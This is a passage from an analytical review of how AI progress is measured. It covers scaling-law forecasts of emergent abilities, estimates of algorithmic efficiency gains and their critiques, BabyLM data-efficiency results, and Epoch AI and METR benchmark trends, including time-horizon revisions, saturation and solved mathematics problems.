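The best reply to this scepticism is that task scores can be predictable when researchers keep the training text and the test fixed. In the experiment with English and Chinese text, the scores of models of different sizes fell on almost the same curve when plotted against loss. On the eight datasets without a threshold, the correlation between loss and score was −0.96 or stronger. These results come from models the team had already trained, so they do not prove that the curve would extend to much larger ones. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might make such forecasts reliable, much as researchers eventually learned to train neural networks without frequent failures.

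Some abilities can be predicted before any model shows them. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) builds on the finding that finetuning a small model on examples of a task can make the jump in performance appear earlier. From several of these experiments, the method estimates when the jump will occur in models that haven't been finetuned. The team tested it on MMLU and three other benchmarks with the OpenLLaMA models. No version with 3 billion parameters scored above chance, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion did by the end of training. The paper reports that the method can accurately predict when the abilities emerge. The models span about a fourfold range in size, much less than many forecasts for frontier models would need to cover.

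Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found another signal in seemingly flat scores by grouping benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again, while scores on hard questions fell and then rose. At first these changes cancelled out, so the total barely moved. It began to climb when scores on the easy questions started to rise again. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to predict both the point where the total starts to climb and the scores beyond it.

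Another approach replaces general validation loss with the loss on the task's own correct answers. Llama 3's developers first predicted this loss from compute, then predicted the task score from the loss. This avoids choosing an unrelated validation text, but the link between compute and task loss still depends on how much relevant material the training text contains.

A developer who runs short of fresh web text and switches to filtered or synthetic text would therefore have to recheck these relationships with small models trained on the new text. Measuring the loss alone would not be enough. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

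## Retraining old methods to measure efficiency gains

Forecasts from small models assume a fixed training method, but developers change their methods every year. Researchers usually measure such a change by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. They can estimate this gain by comparing published models from different years, or by training models with old and new methods side by side. A widely cited estimate based on published models is that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade, but experiments on small models account for a gain of less than 100 times.

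### An estimate from 231 published models

The 22,000× figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compares models published from 2012 to 2023 by their loss on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank. Later models usually had better methods, more parameters and more text all at once. To separate these effects, the team fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and data become more valuable each year:

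L = A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the publication date in years, g is the growth rate of parameter efficiency, and h is the growth rate of data efficiency. If a newer model has a lower loss than an older one with the same N and D, the fit attributes the difference to the date. Since compute is proportional to N × D, compute efficiency grows at the rate g + h. The fitted values are g = 0.06 and h = 0.90, so compute efficiency grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given loss halves about every nine months. The team's main estimate is eight months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months.

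The 22,000× figure is an extrapolation from 2014 to 2023, though later papers often date it from 2012. The total is very uncertain because any error in the halving time compounds. Over nine years, a halving time of 14 months gives a gain of about 200×, and one of 5 months gives about 3 million×. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×, and according to the paper, recent methods may bring little benefit to small models.

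A simpler approach is to choose a level of performance and track how much compute models need to reach it. The measured rate of progress depends on the level chosen. In image classification, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.7 months. The second figure is probably noisy, but such a difference is hard to explain if methods bring the same gain at every scale.

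### Developers who choose their own compute

The formula gives every developer in a given year the same efficiency. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some developers have better methods than others, which affects how much data and compute they choose to use.

Suppose a lab with good methods trains on one trillion tokens, and a lab with poor methods needs four trillion to reach the same loss. A statistical fit that doesn't account for the quality of their methods would show no benefit from quadrupling the data, so its estimate of the data exponent β would be too small. It would then attribute too little of the fall in loss over the years to larger datasets and too much to the date.

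The fitted β was 0.04, whereas controlled experiments with a fixed method gave about 0.37. As a first pass, Whitfill takes this to mean that the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. Taken literally, dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce a total gain of 22,000× to about 3×, because rates compound.

But the exponents could differ for other reasons. The missing loss floor in the 2024 formula probably doesn't explain the low exponent, because the team obtained similar exponents when they included one. The bias could also have the opposite sign if the labs with the best methods have the largest datasets. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared to be 93% when labs with better methods used less data, and 16.5% when they used more.

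Anson Ho, who co-wrote the study, accepts much of this criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho still thinks efficiency improves several-fold each year, because different estimation methods agree on this. Ho's best guess, which includes gains from training after the initial next-token stage, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

### Reverting one component at a time

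Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
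|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying the gains from individual components overstates the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together to approximate an early transformer, they measured a gain of only 1.33×, whereas multiplying the individual gains predicted 3.55×. They attribute the gap to components being suited to each other. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

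The experiments also included the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can use earlier tokens directly. At the same target loss, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates of the gains from changes they could not test. These were about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, at most 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenisers. Multiplying these by the 7.9× from the experiments gives about 76×. The 22,000× estimate is about 290 times larger.

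### Why the gain can grow with compute

A gain measured in a small model may not apply to a large one. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on web text and fitted a power law to each design's reducible loss. The exponent for compute was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the early-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

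Different exponents make the gain depend on compute. Let the old method's reducible loss be A·C^(−a) and the new method's be A′·C^(−a′). The gain f is the factor for which the new method reaches the same loss with C/f:

A·C^(−a) = A′·(C/f)^(−a′)

Solving for f gives

f = (A/A′)^(1/a′) · C^(1 − a/a′)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every C. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the gain is proportional to C^0.28, so it nearly doubles for every tenfold increase in the old method's compute. The gain is also proportional to the new model's compute, C/f, raised to the power a′/a − 1, or about 0.39.

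Now suppose that developers adopt the transformer and then invent nothing more. The table shows how their measured efficiency would still change each year.

| Growth of training compute | Measured gain relative to LSTMs | Measured gain relative to transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 1.9× a year | None |
| 2.5× a year | 1.4× a year | None |
| None | None | None |

The same models show exponential progress in methods when measured against LSTMs and no progress when measured against transformers. Gundlach and colleagues get a similar figure from their own compute trend, about 1.6× a year relative to LSTMs. A trend in efficiency over time can therefore depend partly on growing compute, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing.

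Their other scale-dependent change is the switch from Kaplan's suboptimal split of compute between parameters and data to Hoffmann's. They calculated this gain from the two sets of formulas instead of training models, and assumed that developers had followed Kaplan's advice. They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm of the total |
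|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's split | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other tested changes and mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Efficiency gains multiply, so each change's share of the total is calculated on a log scale. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed total. That total is equivalent to a gain of 2.1× a year, compared with 2.8× estimated from published models, which leaves a cumulative factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data, better tokenisers and many small improvements could explain the gap, but so could an error in the extrapolation.

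### Small models and a long extrapolation

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. With 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. Even the 29× figure seems partly extrapolated, since the fitted LSTM curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at around 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

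The total is very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between them by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total throughout that range, so the estimate of their share is more credible than the total, though it still assumes that both curves remain power laws far beyond the data.

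The LSTM baseline may also be too weak. It had only one layer, though developers usually add layers as models grow. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size tested and had an even smaller exponent, so one layer was a reasonable choice at this scale, but a deeper LSTM might still do better with thousands of times more compute. The transformer was trained with 128 tokens of context, while the LSTM's training passed errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, which could have made it harder for the LSTM to learn from distant words. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could improve LSTM scaling, which few researchers have studied. They point out that plain gradient descent long seemed much worse than Adam for transformers, until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

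Results from larger models give the fitted curves some support. The curves put the transformer's advantage at about 77× at 2017 levels of compute, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites a translation benchmark on which a transformer matched an older recurrent model with 61 times less compute. But that paper's own estimate of the transformer's advantage was only 7.2× (interval 3.3× to 45.7×), even at the compute of recent frontier models. More observational data of the same kind may not help much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) could not test for scale dependence because too few of its starting models covered a wide range of compute.

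*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the case against constant gains as conclusive. It considers an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. Better methods then raise capability only while A is below T. If T stopped growing, capability would rise to T² and stay there, no matter how much more research was done.

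Some progress could continue without growing compute. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that methods improve by about 1.6× a year with model size and data held fixed. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

### Better data or better training recipes

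*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) similarly argues that most of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. Developers spend heavily on data and select it for the skills they want to measure. Llama 2 may well be better than the newer Qwen3 at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests this. A model trained on better-targeted text therefore looks more efficient, even if its architecture and optimiser are unchanged.

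An experiment from September 2026 tested this directly. Gundlach and colleagues cite it as evidence that newer datasets could matter more. The researchers combined seven published training recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. They trained models on these combinations using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

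At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× (1.51× a year), and changing the recipe gave 3.7× (1.24× a year). Changing both together gave only about 15× over six years (1.57× a year), compared with the 44× obtained by multiplying the two separate gains. The gains overlap, much as they did when Gundlach and colleagues combined components.

The 12.0× for data seems to contradict the earlier estimate of at most 3×, but the two figures measure different things.

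| | LSTM and transformer experiments | Recipes and datasets crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2023 | 2019–2025 |
| Measure | Loss on one web dataset | Average score on ten benchmarks |
| Source of the data estimate | An earlier comparison of web datasets | New training runs |
| Compute behind the data estimate | 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP | Up to 10^19 FLOP |
| Gain from data | At most 3× | 12.0× |

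Gundlach and colleagues kept the text fixed because a loss measured on one dataset is weak evidence of another's quality. They took the 3× figure from a published comparison of older web datasets and left it out of their 3,360× total. That comparison came from the developers of DCLM-Baseline, who claimed about 10× for their own newer dataset, much closer to 12.0×. The 2025 text in the crossed experiment came from UltraFineWeb, whose developers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

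Measured gains also depend on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents and code, did worse than those trained on the 2019 text. Such material probably helps little on simple English questions and might have helped more on a programming test.

The two experiments showed largely similar results for training recipes, with modest gains from changes made after the transformer, at least in small models. Newer recipes also make very large training runs possible, an important benefit that neither experiment captures. A change that keeps a run stable across thousands of chips may save no compute in a model small enough to train without it.

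The 12.0× figure also depends on the supply of text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, so even the 2019 collection, with about 9 billion, was large enough to avoid repetition. The newer collections are mostly selections from the same web archive. Selecting the best pages works well when a developer needs only a small part of that archive, but Mohri and colleagues found in filtering experiments that the advantage can shrink or reverse in larger models that need more text than a strict filter leaves.

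### Less compute or less text

Greater compute efficiency lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations, and greater data efficiency lets them reach it with less unique text. A single change can improve one and worsen the other. Hoffmann's split saves compute by training smaller models on more text, so it needs more data for the same compute budget. Strict filters also save compute but discard text, while ensembles trained on repeated text need less unique text but more compute.

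No reliable trend exists for data efficiency in language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes almost all the progress in published models to data efficiency, which grew by about 2.5× a year in its fit, while parameter efficiency grew by only 6%. But neither rate was statistically distinguishable from zero, and only their sum was well determined. According to Ho, small changes to the fitting procedure could attribute most of the gain to parameters instead. The paper also cannot distinguish better text from better use of the same text. A developer who runs out of text would benefit from using it better but might have no way to obtain better text.

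Results from other fields disagree. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* concluded that new methods had eased limits on compute more than limits on data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites work by Dorner on reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. In that work, the experience needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months. But a program that plays video games can generate as much experience as its developer can pay for, so this trend may not apply to human text.

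### Comparisons with human learners

Children learn to speak from far less language than any leading model trains on. BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, chosen to match the amount people typically learn language from. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trained on about 24 trillion words, 240,000 times as many.

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the competition's rules limit words and passes over the text but not FLOP. This makes the competition a better test of data efficiency than of compute efficiency. Since 2025, entrants may process at most a billion words in total, or ten passes over the full word budget. The organisers introduced this limit partly because more passes had improved scores in 2024, which favoured teams with more compute, and partly because children don't hear the same sentences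 hundreds of times.

Models seem to need relatively little text to learn grammar. According to Wilcox et al. (2025), the first round of the BabyLM competition showed that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from 100 million words, though not by mechanisms that plausibly resemble human learning. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some 2025 entries did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. On a broader set of language-understanding tasks, entries remained below both Llama and humans. One paper at the accompanying workshop found that models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children at recognising when a speaker breaks the normal conventions of conversation.

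Year-to-year progress is hard to see. The organisers retrained the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, as a baseline for 2025. With 100 million words of training data, its best version scored 63.0 on language tasks, while the 2025 winner scored 58.4. With 10 million words, the 2025 winner was slightly ahead, at 58.3 against 57.3. Only four teams entered the larger text-only track, so this is weak evidence that methods have stopped improving. The results suggest, though, that the data savings in other experiments haven't yet led to steady annual progress towards human efficiency. The amount of compute used for training had little relation to scores in either track, so more compute was no clear remedy.

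The 2026 results do not extend this comparison because the tests changed. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the public ranking for the 10-million-word track as of September 8. The paper's model led with an overall score of 42.25, and the eight best entries from other teams scored between 40.67 and 41.80. On a test of everyday physical common sense, the listed models scored between 36 and 41, where random guessing would score 37.5. They did much better on grammar, scoring between 67 and 73.

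Some abilities may require more text than the competition allows. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to replace some of the fine-tuning tests with prompts, but found that the models could not reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. They cite research finding that the attention heads needed for this developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Those models were trained in the usual way, and the organisers hope better methods will lower the number.

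Comparisons with children are also uneven, because children see objects, hear tone of voice and get responses to what they say. Adding these kinds of input to the competition has not yet produced better models. In 2025, entries that learned from a teacher model's feedback generally scored below those trained on text alone, and the only new entry trained on both images and text did worse than the baselines.

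Entries that use a larger model to prepare their training text have an advantage, because the 100-million-word budget counts the text used to train the small model but not the text used to train the larger one. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes an entry that led the multilingual track at submission. Its developers improved its training text by having a larger language model summarise and translate the organisers' English data.

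## Measured rates of progress on benchmarks

While efficiency studies hold performance fixed, benchmark trends follow the best available models over time, whatever mix of compute, text and methods their developers used. Two of the most cited measures, Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, have risen faster since 2024 than before. METR concluded in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed again.

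### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. At first almost every model fails it, and later almost every model passes, so it no longer separates them. The ECI gets around this by joining many benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In its common form, the chance of success is

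p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a sets how sharply the success rate changes with the gap between them. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above it succeeds 88% of the time.

The fit can put all the models on one scale because the benchmarks have models in common. If an old model and a middling one have scores on the same easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one have scores on the same hard benchmark, the fit can compare the old model with the new one even though they share no benchmark. The data don't determine the scale's zero or its unit, so Epoch AI fixes both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

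Scores for older models are less certain. In an Epoch AI table covering models up to December 2025, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 with an interval from 115 to 133. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154 with an interval from 152 to 158. Any claim that progress sped up depends on the less certain early scores as well as the recent ones.

### Human time as a unit

An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, but METR's time horizon is measured in minutes and hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR calculates it. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks,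 METR had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate.

Each model then attempts the tasks several times on its own. METR's original method fits a separate curve for each model,

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. The horizon is the t at which p is 50%, which works out as 2^(α/β).

A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and, for illustration, β = 0.6 would succeed on 23% of four-hour tasks and 77% of 15-minute tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be only a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR's calculation of both horizons leaves out how long the model itself works.

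The human times also depend on whom METR hires and how it pays them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the testers come mainly from the professional networks of METR's staff and average about five years of relevant experience. They earn a bonus for beating everyone else's time. The paper says METR accepts that this pushes its estimates towards a lower bound on human time.

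### Eight curves and four metrics

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four metrics to test whether progress had sped up. The metrics were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

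More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch compared the curves on data not used to fit them. For example, it fitted each curve to the ECI scores available in June 2024 and measured the curve's error over the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one observation and refitting the curves each time, until the data ran out. Epoch also counted a curve among the best if leaving out a single observation, or a tenth of the daily data, could plausibly have ranked it first.

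On three of the four metrics, the two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves did about as well on individual metrics, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Using only METR's data, Moss (2026) similarly found in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that four reasonable curves fit the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

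The test is good evidence against a single straight line but weaker evidence for the particular split. The curves were fitted without later data, but the researchers chose which curves to try knowing that reasoning models had arrived and that scores had jumped. They therefore had a reason to include a second line that nobody fitting curves in June 2024 would have had.

WeirdML was the only benchmark that showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line fit its scores best. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not done much reinforcement learning under such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the rate of progress.

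### When the break came and what changed

Alongside its earlier table, Epoch estimated that the ECI frontier (the best score so far) began to rise 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the ECI frontier sped up. The dates are too imprecise to rule out a common cause, but changes in training that began before those models came out may also have contributed.

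Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that models had improved by 14 points a year since then. At that rate, it takes 17 months to gain the number of points that separates Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, compared with 40 months at the 6 points a year of models without reasoning training.

Faster growth in total training compute, the best-measured input, doesn't seem to explain why the calendar trend sped up, since Epoch gives a single steady growth rate for that compute from 2020 onwards. Epoch points out that other inputs did change. Within a few months, developers began to use more compute when models answer questions, gave reinforcement learning a larger part in training, and released models that write out their reasoning. These effects can't be separated with the available data. If the faster trend depends on rapid growth in reinforcement-learning compute, it could slow once that compute makes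 up most of a training budget.

### METR's doubling time and its change of tasks

The seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 came from METR's original tasks, which it revised in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also switched testing software. The table shows the doubling times before and after the revision, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

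| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row match partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting those models. In the second row, growth rises from 4.6× to 6.9× a year, even though the period and most of the models are the same.

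The change came from both ends of the series. The figure for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, rose from 289 minutes to 320. These two models are 5.7 doublings apart on the original tasks, or one every 172 days, and 6.5 doublings apart on the revised tasks, or one every 151 days. GPT-5's figure rose the most, from 138 minutes to 214.

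METR compared five models on the original tasks under both kinds of software and found mostly small differences, so the tasks account for most of the change. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The revision also doesn't independently confirm the trend because, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out, the two suites share 155 tasks.

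The statistical method also affects the measured rate of progress, though less. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its curve fitting that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, which makes growth look slower.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, citing The Information: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

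A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. This is much faster than the original seven months, but it lies between the January figures of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The drop from seven months to 3.6 therefore reflects changes in the tasks and starting date as well as a real change in pace, and it doesn't show that the doubling time kept shrinking during 2026.

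### Equal multiples of human time

On METR's chart, an increase from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI, and fitted the curve to METR's results for 26 models.

The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 4. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain.

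Their two models predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the standard method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which belong to the GPT-4 era. For most individual AI models, the difference was within the margin of error.

In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by the same model at the same task, either every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. If the attempts were independent, the share would be about 60%. Running a model ten more times on the same task therefore adds little information, and only more tasks would help much.

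The flat stretch is weaker evidence against acceleration than it appears. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's straight-line method seems to have tracked ability on its tasks well but given the wrong number of minutes for some models. The exponential trend still holds as a trend in ability, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute, but a statement such as "the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 15" is less informative than it seems.

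They also see no reason for the conversion to stay straight beyond the longest tasks in the 228-task suite, which take about 30 hours. If week-long tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, horizons could rise sharply with little change in ability. If they were much more difficult, horizons could stall while models kept improving.

### Errors in the human times

METR's method treats the time humans take on each task as exact. These times come from few attempts, leave out people who failed, and are sometimes guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) drops the assumption that they are exact. Counting the failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the time the horizons take to double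 changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The trend is more reliable than the horizons because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor. This moves all the points on the chart up or down together, so the slope stays the same. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the slope.

ErnestScribbler identifies one such error that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and METR would have underestimated both recent models' horizons and the pace of progress. Correcting a twofold error for the longest tasks would add one doubling between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and shorten the doubling time from 151 days to 131.

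### Saturation

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and a test can locate it only if the test contains enough tasks that the model fails. By early 2026, METR's suite had few such tasks left. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

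The long tasks that determine such an estimate are also the least well measured. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Adding long tasks still helped narrow the interval. When METR revised the suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

Saturation affects comparisons between periods as well as individual scores. If the newest models have the widest intervals, the data are least informative about the most recent months, when a further acceleration or a slowdown would appear. METR's November suite extends the range, but checking the estimated times for the longest tasks requires people to spend weeks on them.

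### Training for the test

Contamination in the narrow sense means that the training data contains test questions or answers. In a broader sense, it includes training on tasks similar to those in the test, which is harder to detect and not improper. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) noted that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes raised a model's time horizon considerably. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning problems, and OpenAI had openly trained its coding models for such work.

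Models trained this way do get better at the tasks in the test, but their scores exaggerate how much they have improved at other tasks. WeirdML may be an example of those other tasks, if Epoch is right that developers have not trained for its unusual conditions. Beren argues that much apparent progress in efficiency comes from data chosen for the skills people measure, and the same argument applies to benchmark trends.

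### Tasks that a computer can mark

All three metrics that accelerated in Epoch's study focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which provides the reliable reward signal that reinforcement learning needs. Epoch cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in other ways too. METR rated each task on 16 sources of "messiness", such as unclear scope or dependence on outside context. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8.

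For the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of these designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

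These results show that models are worse at judgment than at coding, but they don't show whether judgment is improving more slowly. A low score could follow rapid progress from an even lower one. If designs are judged only as useful or not, scores would stay at zero until the designs became good enough, even if they were improving. Measuring the rate of improvement would require results from several generations of models on the same tasks.

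*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The horizon on OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

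The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, and that conversion may account for part of the difference. A constant gap would not affect the rate of progress. The slower growth is more relevant to the acceleration, but the data cover only four months at one company.

### Solved mathematical problems

Open problems in mathematics offer a check on the benchmarks. Models cannot have trained on solutions that did not yet exist, evaluators did not choose the problems, and many remain unsolved.

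In mid-2025, the headline result in AI mathematics was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by December 2026, AI systems and people with heavy AI assistance had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. These include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November using the company's models. djbinder sees no precedent for this in the history of science.

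*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained full or partial AI solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems. Only 78 of the 372 (21%) were counterexamples, where a large search can replace insight, and most of the rest were general proofs.

Steady improvement in ability can produce a sudden wave of solutions. If a problem counts only once it is completely solved, no results appear until models reach the difficulty of the easiest open problems, and then many appear in quick succession. The same thing happens with exact-match scores on long answers. The pace also depends on effort, and OpenAI could put thousands of problems to a model at a cost that Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000 per result.

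The solved problems are therefore good evidence that benchmark gains in mathematics reflect a real ability, but they provide little evidence about whether that ability is accelerating. They also can't show how general the acceleration is, because mathematics is the clearest example of a field where a computer can check the answer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

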